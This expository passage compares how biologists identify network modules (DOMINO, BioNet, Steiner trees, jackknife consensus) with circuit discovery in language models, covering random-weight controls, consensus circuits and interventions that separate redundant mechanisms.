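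Real modules are also harder to find in denser networks. *A network embedding approach to identify active modules in biological interaction networks* (2023) tested several methods on simulated modules of 10 and 20 genes. It measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is 1 if a method returns exactly the right genes and 0 if it returns none of them. The median F1 of the paper's own method, AMINE, fell from 0.76 on a sparse network to just above 0.5 on a denser one. On the denser network, BioNet was about as accurate as a baseline that used only p-values, and the modules it returned had a median size of more than 75 genes.

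GPT-2 small's graph is so dense that knowing two components are neighbours is almost no help in telling whether they work together. There are also few ways to rearrange its edges, so a random network with the same degrees would look almost the same as the real one.

The ordinary hub problem is milder for circuits, because the architecture determines each node's degree. Every attention head in GPT-2 small has between 412 and 434 edges, counting both incoming and outgoing. The MLPs vary more, from 421 edges in the first layer to 157 in the last.

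But EAP scores can themselves create hubs, because a large gradient at a component tends to give many of the edges into it high scores. A researcher can test for this by shuffling scores only among edges that enter the same component. Each component keeps the same number of selected inputs but receives them from random sources. If the shuffled circuit is as faithful as the original, the method has found important components but not the connections between them.

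### Evidence that networks help

Network methods have had successes too. Their main advantage is that they can combine signals too weak to detect separately. Suppose nine neighbouring genes each have a z-score of 1.5. No single gene stands out, but their combined z-score is 9 × 1.5 / √9 = 4.5, which would be strong evidence if biologists had chosen the group in advance. This matters most for GWAS, where hundreds or thousands of variants can each have a tiny effect. Levi and colleagues cite network analyses of this kind that found new processes involved in schizophrenia, type 2 diabetes and inflammatory bowel disease.

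Other tests have compared the results with known biology. Sadeghi and Fröhlich report that Scott and colleagues used an approximate Steiner tree method to recover, with high accuracy, the known networks that regulate yeast's response to heat. Arici and Tuncbag also tested Steiner forest methods on curated pathways.

Tests against known biology can be circular, because curators may use the same experiments to define a pathway and to draw the network. Levi and colleagues reduced this problem by ignoring GO labels that came from physical interactions, expression patterns and some other experiments. On gene expression data, 88% of DOMINO's terms still passed the shuffling test with a network of 8,272 proteins, and 94% passed with one of 11,972. So large networks contain useful information, but requiring connectivity may not be enough to extract it.

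Biologists combine weak signals from neighbours because they can't easily find nine times as many patients. There is less reason to do this for circuits, because running nine times as many prompts also triples an edge's z-score, from 1.5 to 4.5, without assuming that its neighbours have similar roles.

### Consensus modules

Even with perfect scores, the best module may not be unique. In a study of male pattern baldness, Sadeghi and Fröhlich looked for the smallest tree connecting AR, the androgen receptor gene, and HDAC9. They found seven equally small trees, each joining the two genes through a different third gene. An exact solver could return any of the seven and prove that no tree is smaller. Sadeghi and Fröhlich merge equally small trees into one network because the data give no basis for choosing among them.

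The results also change a good deal when some of the data is left out, even for the most stable method. Levi and colleagues repeated their analysis on random subsets containing 80% of the data and compared the validated terms with those from the full dataset. For gene expression, the average F1 was 0.49 for DOMINO, 0.44 for NetBox, 0.18 for BioNet and 0.05 for greedy jActiveModules.

In 2012, Beisser and colleagues proposed a remedy based on the jackknife, which resamples data by leaving out part of it each time. They found the optimal module for each reduced dataset and counted how often each gene and interaction appeared. These counts, called support values, show which regions of the module are stable. They then summarized all the modules in one consensus module.

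Using support values as scores in a second optimization guarantees that the selected edges connect, which a vote does not. In the earlier example, a 90% vote kept the edge from the input to head A but dropped both routes onward, through head B and head C, because each appeared in only half the runs. Suppose we instead subtract 0.4 from each edge's support and find the valid circuit with the highest total score. The first edge then scores 0.6 and the other four score 0.1 each, so the best circuit contains both routes.

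The result still depends on the amount subtracted. If that amount is 0.6, the first edge scores 0.4 and the others score −0.1 each. The best circuit then contains only one of the two routes, and which one the solver returns is arbitrary.

ROBUST, a method from Bernett and colleagues (2022), handles ties by looking for different solutions. It computes a series of Steiner trees that connect known disease genes. After each tree, it lowers the priority of the connecting proteins it has already used, so that later trees tend to use others. It then keeps the proteins that appear in enough of the trees. This favors proteins with no good substitute, since any one of seven equivalent connectors appears in only some of the trees.

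Chen, Jin and colleagues similarly identified the edges that all their alternative IOI circuits shared. A low threshold would also keep backup routes, as in the example with heads B and C. A researcher needs these routes to describe the whole mechanism.

Different algorithms can also produce different results that are each useful. *Assessment of network module identification across complex diseases* (2019) reports on a competition between methods that divide a network into modules without using gene scores. The best methods included several very different kinds, and the organizers recommend combining them because they find complementary modules.

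A program that always selects the same hubs will produce stable results whatever the experiment, so agreement between runs is not evidence that a module is correct. For circuits, a consensus is more useful for finding candidates that researchers can then test on new prompts.

### Random controls for neural networks

Researchers have started to apply the same kind of test to neural networks. Shi and colleagues (2024) developed hypothesis tests for circuits, including comparisons with random circuits, and applied them to six circuits from earlier papers. Circuits built into a model by hand met the ideal criteria, while circuits discovered in trained transformers met them to varying degrees.

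The strength of such a test depends on the random circuits. A random 1% of GPT-2 small's edges will probably omit the edge from the embedding to the first MLP, which several tasks depend on, so almost any sensible method will find a better circuit. A stricter test would use random circuits that include that edge, have the same number of edges in each layer as the real circuit, and have a valid path for every component. If the real circuit still performed better, the difference would have to come from its particular connections.

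*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) also argues for random models. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard software found regions of its brain that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The software had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

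The paper reproduces this mistake with BERT, a language model from 2018. The researchers gave BERT random weights, so it had learned nothing, and ran it on 300 film reviews. Some patterns in its activations still correlated with whether a review was positive, at the usual 5% significance level. A correction for multiple tests would remove these correlations, but some other false findings are strong enough to survive it.

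To catch those, the researchers apply the same interpretability method to B randomized copies of the model. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the real model) / (B + 1).

Twenty copies can be enough for a test at the 5% level, because the smallest possible p-value is then 1/21, or about 0.048.

One test compared probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information from a model's activations, on a trained BERT and on 100 random copies. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random copies.

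A third test probed Pythia-160M, a small language model, for the geographic locations of places. In this test, the random copies kept the trained token embeddings. A probe explained about 45% of the variation in location from the embeddings alone and about 38% after the last random layer. The trained layers did significantly better than the random ones by the last layer, but much of the information was already present before the first. In a comparison with guessing, all of it would have been credited to the model's internal computation.

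These experiments tested probes, and applying the test to circuits takes more care. A model with random weights can't do IOI, so its logit differences on clean and corrupted prompts will be nearly equal, which makes faithfulness erratic. A researcher could instead compare how closely circuits of the same size match each model's full output distribution, scaled by how much that distribution changes between clean and corrupted prompts.

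If small circuits matched random models as well as trained ones, a close match would be weak evidence about what the trained model had learned. This is plausible, because exhaustive searches of toy networks, cited in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, found several incompatible explanations even when the weights were random.

Random controls don't help when a model has several sufficient mechanisms. In the paper's example, two nodes A and B both copy an input X, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A circuit containing only A reproduces the output perfectly, and so does one containing only B. Requiring the smallest circuit doesn't determine which to choose, because the two are the same size and exchanging A and B leaves the model unchanged.

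Interventions can tell these circuits apart. If we set X to 0 and force A to 1, the full model outputs 1, but the circuit with only B lacks A and outputs 0. Forcing B to 1 instead rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, so only the circuit with both nodes matches the full model in every case. Biologists can rarely do such an experiment for each candidate module, but on a model it takes a single run. In a large network, it is hard to know which components to force, because a backup route may be active on some prompts and not on others.
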